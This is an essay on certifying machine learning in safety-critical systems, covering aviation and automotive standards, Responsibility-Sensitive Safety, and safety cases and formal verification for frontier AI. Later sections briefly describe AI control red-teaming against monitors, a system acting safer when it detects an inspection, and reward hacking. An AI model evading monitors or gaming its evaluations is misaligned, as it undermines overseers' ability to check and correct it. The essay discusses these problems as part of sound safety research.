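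Proof seems to have a modest role in this process. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe a "performance-based approach", in which safety means performing above set thresholds with an acceptable error. An engineer could offer a proof as evidence in the fourth step, but the approach appears to rely mainly on measured performance. Engineers could still use DO-333 in the fifth step because the existing software standards and their supplements don't change. A proof there could show that the code multiplies and adds the weights correctly without overflowing, but not that the weights themselves are right.

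The committee's documents are not quite consistent about what a network is. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". According to the slides, an installed network is simply software, and is either correct or not. Ford likewise said that Collins's network gives the same output every time for the same input. The slides and Ford are right about the frozen networks in the draft, as Zakrzewski was about fuel gauges. The uncertainty is about whether the network gives good answers to inputs that nobody has tried.

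The first edition covers only networks trained in advance on labelled examples. It goes only up to level C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the more critical levels, A and B. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

As far as public records show, the committee had not published the standard by early December 2026. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments from August to mid-September of that year, and the slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date also passed, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with target dates of 31 December for the standard and June 2027 for three supporting reports.

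The delay is a problem for EASA, which wants the standard to support its new rules. The FAA objects more fundamentally that the draft focuses too much on how engineers develop a network and too little on the network installed in the aircraft. It would rather have applicants set requirements for measurable characteristics of the finished network, including its expected error, the completeness of its data, and its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Verifiers can already prove a limit on sensitivity, so the FAA's approach may allow more use of proof than the committee's.

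### What regulators have approved

| Function | Developer | Status in December 2026 | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway overrun warning | Embraer | Approved in Brazil and Europe | Not announced, probably C or D |
| Recommended cruise level | Collins Aerospace | FAA has accepted the method of compliance | D |
| Visual traffic detection | Daedalean | No approval announced | C intended |

Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) is the strongest case. ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, announced a special condition for it on 29 December 2025. The system uses frozen neural networks because they run quickly and need little memory. It is an AI Level 1 system that gives warnings but cannot operate the aircraft's controls.

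In July 2026 EASA approved the ROAAS for Embraer's E2 airliners, after ANAC had certified it earlier in the year. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) explains that the system repeatedly recalculates whether the runway is long enough, using the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capacity and the state of the runway. This is almost certainly the system in ANAC's announcement, although the announcement doesn't name the aircraft and neither this article nor AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions neural networks. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had also expected EASA's first AI approvals to be for runway overrun warnings. EASA's exclusion of levels A and B suggests that the networks are at level C or below.

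Certifying traffic detection has taken longer than planned. In a timeline on its website, Daedalean once promised level C certification in 2023 and, in 2024, a level B version that could land an aircraft in an emergency. By June 2025 the company was working with both regulators on one version for aeroplanes and another for helicopters, according to AIN (2025). In October 2025 the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, but neither EASA nor Daedalean appears to have announced a certification since.

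### Data, testing, proof or monitors

Everyone in this debate accepts that a manufacturer will need several kinds of evidence, but they disagree about which kind the argument should mainly rely on when the others are weak.

Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air taxi developer, emphasised data at the 2025 panel. Joby uses machine learning for three functions, including obstacle detection, and Durand said the company has to prove that its training data represents all the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. Ford wanted to verify each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. Ford's view is closer to the FAA's and has a clear advantage, because good data can still produce a bad network. But behaviour on a test set is informative only if the test set represents real flights, so Ford's approach also needs the kind of evidence about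 data that Durand described.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification because it considers formal verification intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. This overstates the difficulty, since verifiers in VNN-COMP have settled some queries about much larger networks. Statistical evidence is also limited by the number of tests. Jon Damush, another member of the panel, said Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection software. Even if these had all been independent tests with no failures, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 5,700. *DEM* (2024), which proposes certifying a classifier's individual outputs, noted that researchers had discussed networks at levels C and D but that none had reached level A.

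Proof is most practical for the functions that are closest to approval. Collins's cruise network replaces a conventional algorithm, and Embraer's networks seem to replace a slower calculation. Engineers can compare such a network with the original over its whole range of inputs, as Zakrzewski did with a fuel table in 2001. It is a little strange, then, that ANAC's announcement doesn't mention proof, and that Bezzecchi and colleagues list only test results as the verification evidence for the cruise function. Testing is probably enough at level D, but at level C a guaranteed error bound would be easy to add for networks this small.

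A camera system has no such original, and runtime monitors look more promising for it than proofs about the network. Durand described layers of hardware and software that detect a fault in a network, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode, much like the designs from DARPA's programme. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents a related idea, the safety net, as a way to certify neural networks by making the surrounding system safe by design. An aircraft landing in fog, though, may have no fallback that works without the network.

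Levels A and B remain the hardest to certify. No test campaign can show a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour, and good records of the data don't measure a failure rate. Monitors seem the most likely route to certification, because engineers can already certify a simple monitor and its fallback under DO-178C, and can add a proof under DO-333.

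## Machine learning in cars and the spread of safety cases

Neural networks were helping to steer and brake cars on public roads years before any regulator approved one for an airliner. Cars are regulated less strictly than aircraft, at least in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Engineers still needed a way to argue that a car with learned components was safe, and the industry's main standard did not provide one. Mobileye, which makes camera systems for driver assistance, proposed a mathematical definition of safe driving and proved that cars following it would not cause collisions. Regulators and most developers chose the safety case instead, and AI laboratories began to borrow it in 2024.

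### ISO 26262 and the pedestrian detector

ISO 26262 covers failures in a car's electronics and software. Engineers list the hazards and give each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, the strictest, depending on how bad the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. For each level, the standard grades development techniques by how strongly it recommends them. At levels C and D it recommends formal verification of software units, but it reserves its top grade, "highly recommended", for more ordinary techniques such as code inspection, so a manufacturer can usually comply without formal proofs.

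Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked how much of the standard still works for a trained network. The standard lists 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. About 40% of those 34 do not apply to a network, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. Some of the others carry over easily. Engineers can still test a network at the edges of its input range and inject faults by breaking links or changing weights.

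A deeper problem is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can fully specify a component and check each stage of the work against that specification. Pedestrian detection has no complete specification, and a training set contains only examples. Salay and colleagues concluded that the standard should relax the requirement for such functions and ask for partial specifications where they exist. If a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, for example, the car can reject detections of anything taller. This removes a few false alarms but doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian, which is the more dangerous error. To deal with missed pedestrians, they suggested redundancy, with several recognisers trained on different data, or a "safety envelope" that limits the network to actions already known to be safe.

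They also advised against using one network for everything from camera image to steering command, because an assessor could no longer examine the system part by part. Several developers, including Tesla and Wayve, have since moved towards that design. The Waterloo researchers' follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the standard's software requirements and proposed a version of each for learned components.

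### Harm without a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, a danger counts as a hazard only if it comes from a malfunction. Salay and colleagues thought this too narrow. A driver may stop watching the road because the steering assistance is so good, and may gradually lose the skill to take over, which makes the car more dangerous even though nothing has malfunctioned.

The same gap exists in perception. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. No part of the car had broken, and its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded the tracking history it needed to predict her path. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses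 these changing classifications as part of a wider argument that nobody can assure learned perception to the level that critical systems need.

ISO 21448, which first appeared in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022, deals with this kind of harm. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the risk that remains when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They redesign the system to handle known hazardous scenarios, and use extensive driving and simulation to find unknown ones. It is hard to decide when to stop searching, because nobody knows how many scenarios remain undiscovered.

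ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies both ideas to learned components. Like ISO 26262, it covers systematic errors and hardware faults, but it also covers "output insufficiencies", where a network works as built but gives an answer that isn't good enough. Manufacturers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose an architecture and development methods to meet them, and manage the data. The specification also describes properties engineers can use to support a claim that the car is free of unreasonable risk. ISO says it focuses on machine learning in general rather than the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. This is a large omission because deep networks do most of the perception in modern cars.

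### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye started from the same problem of scale as DARPA. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. The researchers thought society would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, and testing whether a car met that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving. After a change to even one line of the planning software, the testing would have to start again. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may not predict how people react to a different one.

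Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets rules for the planner, the part of the software that decides where to drive. No rule can keep a car out of every accident, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it swerve. RSS therefore has the weaker goal that the car never causes an accident. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken".

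The first rule requires a minimum following distance. Suppose the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may brake at any rate up to B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which the proof assumes is less than B.

1. During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
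2. Braking from that speed to a stop takes a further (v_r + aρ)²/2b.
3. The front car covers v_f²/2B before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. It is enough to compare the stopping points because, once the two cars have reached equal speeds, the front one is always the slower and the gap only shrinks until both have stopped.

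Take two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d_min = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 metres.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction, much like the one for the Simplex architecture. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to d_min, the car has time ρ to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of d_min, it cannot hit the front car in the meantime, so each dangerous episode ends without a collision. In traffic, the car calculates the acceleration limit that each neighbour imposes and keeps to the strictest. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

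### What the RSS proof assumes

The values of ρ, a, b and B are assumptions about brakes, roads and other drivers. A gap of 103 metres at 108 km/h is much longer than the 60 metres of a two-second gap, so other cars would keep cutting in. Raising b from 4 to 6 reduces d_min to about 60 metres, but the guarantee then fails on a road too wet for the rear car to brake that hard. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more sharply than B allows, and the rear car would have needed a gap of up to 159 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, since a very cautious choice would bring traffic to a halt.

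The planning proof's biggest assumption is that perception gives it the correct positions and speeds of other vehicles. If the sensors report that the car in front is doing 30 metres per second when it is doing 25, the true safe distance is about 120 metres. A car that keeps the 103 metres the formula gives for the reported speed can therefore crash. If the network misses the car in front altogether, the planner never applies the formula to it.

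Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treated sensing errors separately. They proposed that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, and said that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. The figure is this low because the subsystems' failure probabilities are multiplied. If each of two subsystems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But fog, glare or an odd-looking vehicle could make both fail at once. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that using different versions of a component does increase reliability, but that engineers cannot simply assume the versions fail independently, and that the gain is very hard to estimate. I think the assumption of independence is the weakest part of the original proposal.

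In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), formal methods researchers point out a different fault: Mobileye wrote the equations of motion precisely but never stated the rules in logic, so nobody could derive the rules' consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) filled part of this gap with a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers speeding up and slowing down within a lane, and also applies to Python code generated from the model. Monitors compare the model with cars in a simulator.

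RSS had some influence on standards. A working group that Intel and Mobileye had helped to start published IEEE 2846 in 2022. The standard lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake and how quickly they respond. It does not prescribe RSS or set values for these assumptions. Mobileye uses RSS in its driving systems and Intel released a free software library for it, but the rules have not become the common definition of safe driving that their inventors hoped for.

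### From nuclear plants to driverless cars

Safety cases were in use long before cars used machine learning. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain also required them offshore. An operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, instead of showing that it has followed a list of rules.

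A safety case can also go badly wrong, producing what safety engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, brought safety cases to driverless cars in 2020. It prescribes no technology or pass mark. The developer has to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and the standard lists many things the argument should cover, from unusual pedestrians to maintenance. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds on the road. For example, if the case assumes that the car fails to detect a cyclist at most once in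 a million encounters, the developer has to keep counting those failures. DARPA's programme had aimed for software that would update the safety case automatically.

Developers have published outlines of their own safety cases. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, released a framework in 2021 that breaks the claim that a truck is acceptably safe into narrower claims, including that it drives proficiently and that it fails safely. Waymo described its approach in 2023. These documents show how the arguments are structured, but the companies keep most of the evidence private, so outsiders can judge the structure more easily than the conclusions.

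### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor the vehicles in service.

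Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case its "center of gravity" and notes that the text sets no numerical performance requirements. One provision on automated driving systems (ADS) reads, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". RSS has the same aim, but the provision does not include its formula. A manufacturer could use RSS to define "cause" exactly, or it could argue in some other way.

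The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The first is a global technical regulation, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law. It has no effect in the United States by itself, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not adopt it. China's representative said the country's national rules would build on the draft and add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

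The second text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the regulation on 28 July, and governments then had six months to object. It was therefore still legally a draft in early December 2026 and could not count as adopted until late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force within about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

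### Safety cases for frontier AI

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed building safety cases for advanced AI systems from four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or, for very capable systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Later that year, Marie Buhl and others argued more broadly for the method.

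The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, turned the first two arguments into worked examples. Its cyber template uses the argument from inability. The developer lists ways a model might help an attacker, finds test tasks that are easier than the real attacks, and shows that the model fails them even when skilled testers try to get its best performance. A model that cannot do the easier task presumably cannot do the harder one, but the argument no longer applies once the model passes the tests.

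A later safety case sketch, on AI control, assumes that the model may be trying to cause harm. A red team plays the model and tries to get past the monitors and other safeguards. If the red team fails, and the developer can argue that the real model would do no better, the safeguards are good enough for that deployment. It is hard to show that the real model would do no better, because this requires comparing people's ability to design attacks with the model's.

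Companies took up the idea quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic published three sketches of what parts of a safety case might look like. The companies' commitments are voluntary, and no regulator has the power over them that Britain's nuclear inspectors have over a reactor.

### Objections from safety engineers

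In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York object mainly that AI safety cases start too late. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case with the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. The researchers argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests only confirm that it is. They also found faults in the arguments themselves. In the cyber template, for example, a claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on test results, without an argument for why those results are enough.

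Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment, and said that developers could adapt it to decisions about training. Benjamin Hilton and others at the Institute have discussed earlier stages, including a separate safety case for pretraining. The York researchers reply that separate cases lose the connections between stages.

An early start does give developers more options. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, for example, removes a source of the hazard, which is better than training the finished model to refuse questions about it. But the comparison with engines is limited, because an engineer knows why a thicker blade is less likely to break, while nobody can yet say which training decisions make a model honest. A complete record of those decisions would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a similar record for an engine.

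The York researchers' proposal for handling the risk of human extinction works less well. They suggest applying the British regulatory principle that operators should reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But they also describe the severity of extinction as apparently infinite. If it is, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no cost is ever disproportionate. The principle works only if someone first puts a finite value on extinction.

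Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, criticised company and government frameworks at a conference the Institute held in November 2024. In the frameworks they examined, they found only weak methods such as red teaming, with problems fixed by adjusting the model, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. They wanted defence in depth, including simple, well-verified guards outside the model. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues more generally that engineers should aim for the safe use of AI, and that the field has drifted towards trying to build "safe AI".

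The Institute's control sketch partly answers this objection, because its safeguards are outside the model. But the monitor may itself be a language model, which is much more complex than the simple guard Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind. General-purpose models also have too many uses for a developer to analyse the hazards of each one, as the two engineers acknowledge.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that asking staff to argue for safety will distort their thinking, and would rather they collected evidence about risk. The Nimrod case shows that this worry is reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, is meant to counter this bias by having engineers record specific doubts about any step, called "defeaters", and then refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to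 the cyber template and found confidence difficult to quantify, although the attempt helped to improve the case.

### How much of a safety case is proof?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that aircraft makers verify their software mainly with code reviews, static analysis and testing, "with very little formal verification", and that no modern aircraft has crashed because this verification failed. The fatal errors were in the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, so a proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented them.

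That record is a weaker argument against proof when the system uses machine learning, because code review, one of the main methods behind the record, does not work on a network's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby also think a proof is stronger in principle than statistical testing.

The value of a proof in a safety case depends on the rest of the case. Suppose the claim that a car is safe depends on its planner following safe rules, its perception being accurate enough and its brakes working. If engineers are 95% confident in each, their doubts could add up to 15%, leaving their confidence that the car is safe as low as 85%. A perfect proof about the planner would raise that minimum to 90%. Raising it further would require more confidence in perception or the brakes, and proof helps least with perception.

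The published safety case templates for frontier AI contain no proof about a model's behaviour. The York researchers expect formal methods to struggle with such large and general networks, since people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. Logic has a larger role in the safety argument itself. Assurance 2.0 generally requires each step to be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if the claims supporting it are true, and software tools can help engineers build such arguments. Engineers could also prove properties of the ordinary code around a model, such as the sandbox that confines it or the program that checks its permissions. These proofs would support a control argument without requiring anyone to understand the model.

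## Joint agendas and grants with AI safety researchers, 2013 to 2023

Some AI safety researchers hoped to prove a small core of an AI system safe and leave the rest unproved. Luke Muehlhauser discussed the idea with Jacob Steinhardt in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in summary. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the risks of machines more intelligent than people. He imagined a machine that used any method that worked for vision and movement, while a verified program made the decisions. The inspiration was seL4, an operating system kernel that Gerwin Klein's group in Australia had proved correct in 2009. Muehlhauser thought a verified core a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4 might be possible within a couple of decades.

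Steinhardt doubted that anyone had to prove such systems safe. Steinhardt said that researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program met formal requirements, but that finding requirements that matched what people wanted was much harder, and that few worked on this because they saw no good approach. Joint work between the two communities repeatedly ran into this difficulty over the next ten years.

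### What MIRI asked formal methods researchers

In 2013 and 2014 Muehlhauser interviewed about a dozen researchers in formal methods and related fields. They included Armando Tacchella, who had helped build the first automatic verifier for neural networks, and Kathleen Fisher, whose interview MIRI (2014) published in January. Fisher had started DARPA's HACMS programme and, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher*, now runs ARIA, a British research funding agency.

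Muehlhauser (2014), in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, described two cultures among AI scientists. The first builds a working system and tries to make it safe near the end, while the second thinks strong guarantees are usually possible only if engineers design for safety from the start. Most of the machine learning researchers he had met belonged to the first culture, and Fisher to the second.

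Klein was also firmly in the second. He told Muehlhauser that verifying a finished system was "post-mortem verification", because by then it is too late to fix serious problems. seL4's designers planned it with proof in mind, and it has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million for Linux. Later proofs were easier because the group had already shown that the code matched a simpler description, so it could prove security properties of the description alone. One of these proofs took a twentieth of the original effort.

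Klein also advised designing a system so that the important property is easy to prove. For example, to ensure that no program overwrites a log file, engineers could examine every program that writes files, or they could put a small filter in front of the file system that refuses any attempt to write to the log. With the filter, they would need a proof only about the filter itself and the kernel that stops programs from bypassing it. Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool described a similar plan in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014). He wanted to verify only the part that makes high-level decisions and to keep it small, perhaps a few hundred rules, because verifying very large decision-makers was probably infeasible.

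Muehlhauser also asked how much safety a proof adds. Vassev guessed that formal methods and testing together might give "up to 99%". Johann Schumann, who had worked on NASA's learning flight controllers, thought the gain was substantial but knew of no empirical test of it. In *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Schumann said that a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and that he expected at least as many bugs in a specification as in the code. When asked how to specify that a self-driving car never injures a pedestrian, Vassev suggested listing dangerous situations and a response to each, such as slowing to 20 miles per hour near a school. A proof based on that specification would cover only the situations on the list.

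### The robot and the doorway

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University gave an example of how a proof can improve a specification as well as check it in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014). His group first proved that an obstacle-avoiding robot was safe, assuming that obstacles stay still. When they allowed obstacles to move, the proof failed until they added a limit on the obstacles' speed.

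The researchers could then prove a controller safe, but it kept away from narrow doorways, which they found frustratingly cautious. The caution was justified, although nobody had written a rule about corners, because something might come quickly round the corner before the robot could see it. An unverified controller for the same task collided in tests, and the developers confirmed that partly hidden obstacles were the difficult cases.

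Platzer concluded that verification reduces the question of whether a system is correct to whether its model is right. This helps a lot with a robot on a flat floor, where a few equations describe the motion, but much less when nobody has a good model of the surroundings.

Klein was more doubtful about machines that reason for themselves. If a system's behaviour is truly unexpected, Klein said, by definition nobody can verify that it is safe. This seems too strong, because the Simplex architecture, which Klein recommended in the same interview, doesn't require engineers to predict what the unverified controller will do. They do have to calculate which states the system could reach. This is possible for an aircraft, but nobody knows how to do it for a system that acts by persuading people or writing software.

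### Why MIRI chose a different problem

MIRI's *Groundwork AI safety engineering* (2014) distinguished confirming that a system meets its specification from working out what the specification of a highly intelligent agent should be. MIRI chose mainly the second, partly because far fewer people were working on it, and did not go on to build verification tools. It also worried that a capable system might notice a safety inspection and act to look safer than it was. MIRI still valued proofs, but as very strong evidence rather than certainty, since their assumptions could be wrong.

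One problem it studied came directly from logic. Suppose an agent acts only when a theory T proves the action safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to know that whatever T proves is true. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", it needs

□φ → φ

for every relevant statement φ. But Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. A consistent theory therefore cannot vouch for its own proofs in general, because it would have to vouch for a proof of 0 = 1 and would then prove that 0 = 1. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation has to be weaker than the one before.

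This led to a collaboration in 2015, when Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, a theorem-proving researcher at Cambridge, built a version of "if φ is provable, then φ" in the proof assistant HOL4. They avoided the contradiction by adding an axiom stronger than the usual axioms of set theory, which let them construct a model of HOL4's logic inside the logic itself. They also showed how a hierarchy of such axioms could help to verify systems that replace themselves. The work is solid formal methods research, but it has had little practical use because AI developers do not rely on proofs from the current model to choose the next one.

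### The research priorities of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a conference for AI researchers. With their input, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The paper lists verification first among its four headings on robust AI, followed by validity, security and control, and uses the same four headings in the half about long-term research.

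The citations suggest that MIRI's interviews had some influence. The short-term passage on verification cites 12 numbered works. Klein, Kathleen Fisher, Michael Fisher, Platzer, Schumann and Tacchella, all of whom Muehlhauser had interviewed, wrote or co-wrote at least six of them. Muehlhauser also commented on the text. Anyone surveying the field might have cited some of the same people, but probably not so many.

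A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Russell and colleagues cautioned that such a theorem does not guarantee good behaviour if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. A proof that it maximises the dirt collected would be valid but useless.

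They also noted that statistical guarantees for learning required impractically large samples. A standard result makes the problem clear. If a learner chooses among H possible functions and fits all its training examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most ε, provided that the number of examples is at least

(ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε.

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. If each takes 32 bits, ln H is about 288,000, so guaranteeing an error rate of 0.1% with 99% confidence would take about 288 million examples. Later researchers found tighter bounds for some networks, but verification does not need this calculation because it examines only the network that training produced.

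### Who received the grants

Most of the money that followed went elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round of grants, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Elon Musk was the main donor, and Open Philanthropy recommended a contribution of $1,186,000.

Three grants were clearly for formal methods. Platzer received $200,000, Alex Aiken of Stanford about $101,000, and Kumar about $37,000 to continue the work on self-trusting systems. Together they made up about 5% of the total, a small share for a subject that the priorities had listed first. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also lists $69,000 for Moshe Vardi, one of the founders of modern model checking, but his project was on AI and the future of work.

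Platzer's tool KeYmaera had already been used to analyse ACAS X, but this took considerable effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, the grant was meant to reduce this effort so that more developers would verify physical systems that use AI. It supported work on proof certificates that others can check independently, and a talk at a 2016 workshop on safe AI for physical systems. The group was also rebuilding its tool as KeYmaera X. In the old version, a mistake anywhere in 66,000 lines of code could have produced a false proof. The institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018) reports that the new version's proofs depend on only 2,000 lines. Researchers later used KeYmaera X to prove properties of Mobileye's driving rules.

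Aiken's project started from the observation that bugs in machine learning software tend to go unnoticed. Suppose a program should minimise x² by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the slope, 2x, from x, but a programmer types x instead of 2x. The program still approaches zero, only more slowly, so a test that checks only the final answer misses the error. Aiken proposed proving that such software correctly implements the intended mathematics.

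In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill, also at Stanford and with money from the institute, used Lean to prove that the gradients calculated by a system called Certigrad are correct on average, although the proof treats computer arithmetic as exact. Certigrad trained a small model of handwritten digits almost as fast as ordinary software. The proof rules out a class of programming errors but doesn't establish whether the trained model performs well.

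The grants' most influential result on proof was probably a certified defence from outside formal methods, published by Liang, Aditi Raghunathan and Steinhardt. Liang had a separate grant on detecting failures and making AI robust, and the three acknowledged support from both the institute and Open Philanthropy.

### Two agendas from the summer of 2016

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared within weeks of each other. Three researchers at Berkeley, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, wrote the first for people who knew formal methods. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt wrote the second with colleagues at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, for machine learning researchers. Each lists five problems, and several of them match:

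| Difficulty | *Towards Verified AI* | *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings differ from those the designers expected | Modelling the environment | Robustness to a change in the data |
| Designers cannot state exactly what they want | Formal specification | Avoiding side effects; avoiding reward hacking |
| Checking behaviour costs too much | Faster tools for training, testing and verification | Overseeing a system with little human feedback |
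| The system may do harm as it learns | Designs that are correct by construction | Safe exploration |
| A learned component is hard to describe mathematically | Modelling systems that learn | – |

The third row is a loose match, because Seshia and colleagues addressed a shortage of computing power and Amodei and colleagues a shortage of human attention. The remedies differ more than the problems do. When a system meets unfamiliar surroundings, Seshia and colleagues wanted it to monitor whether the assumptions behind its proof still held. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that recognises unfamiliar data and lowers its confidence or asks a person for help.

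*Concrete Problems* places very little emphasis on formal proof. To address reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, it recommends verifying or testing parts of the system. It also suggests that a highly reliable core might keep the rest in check, which is close to the idea Muehlhauser had put to Steinhardt two years earlier. Its survey of related fields praises the verification of aircraft collision avoidance, to which Platzer had contributed, but says that formal verification is often infeasible for modern machine learning.

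That description was fair in June 2016, before Reluplex. Faster verifiers have since made it less accurate, but the main reason for giving proof a small role remains. For side effects and reward hacking, as for the vacuum cleaner, researchers have to find the right requirement before a proof is useful.

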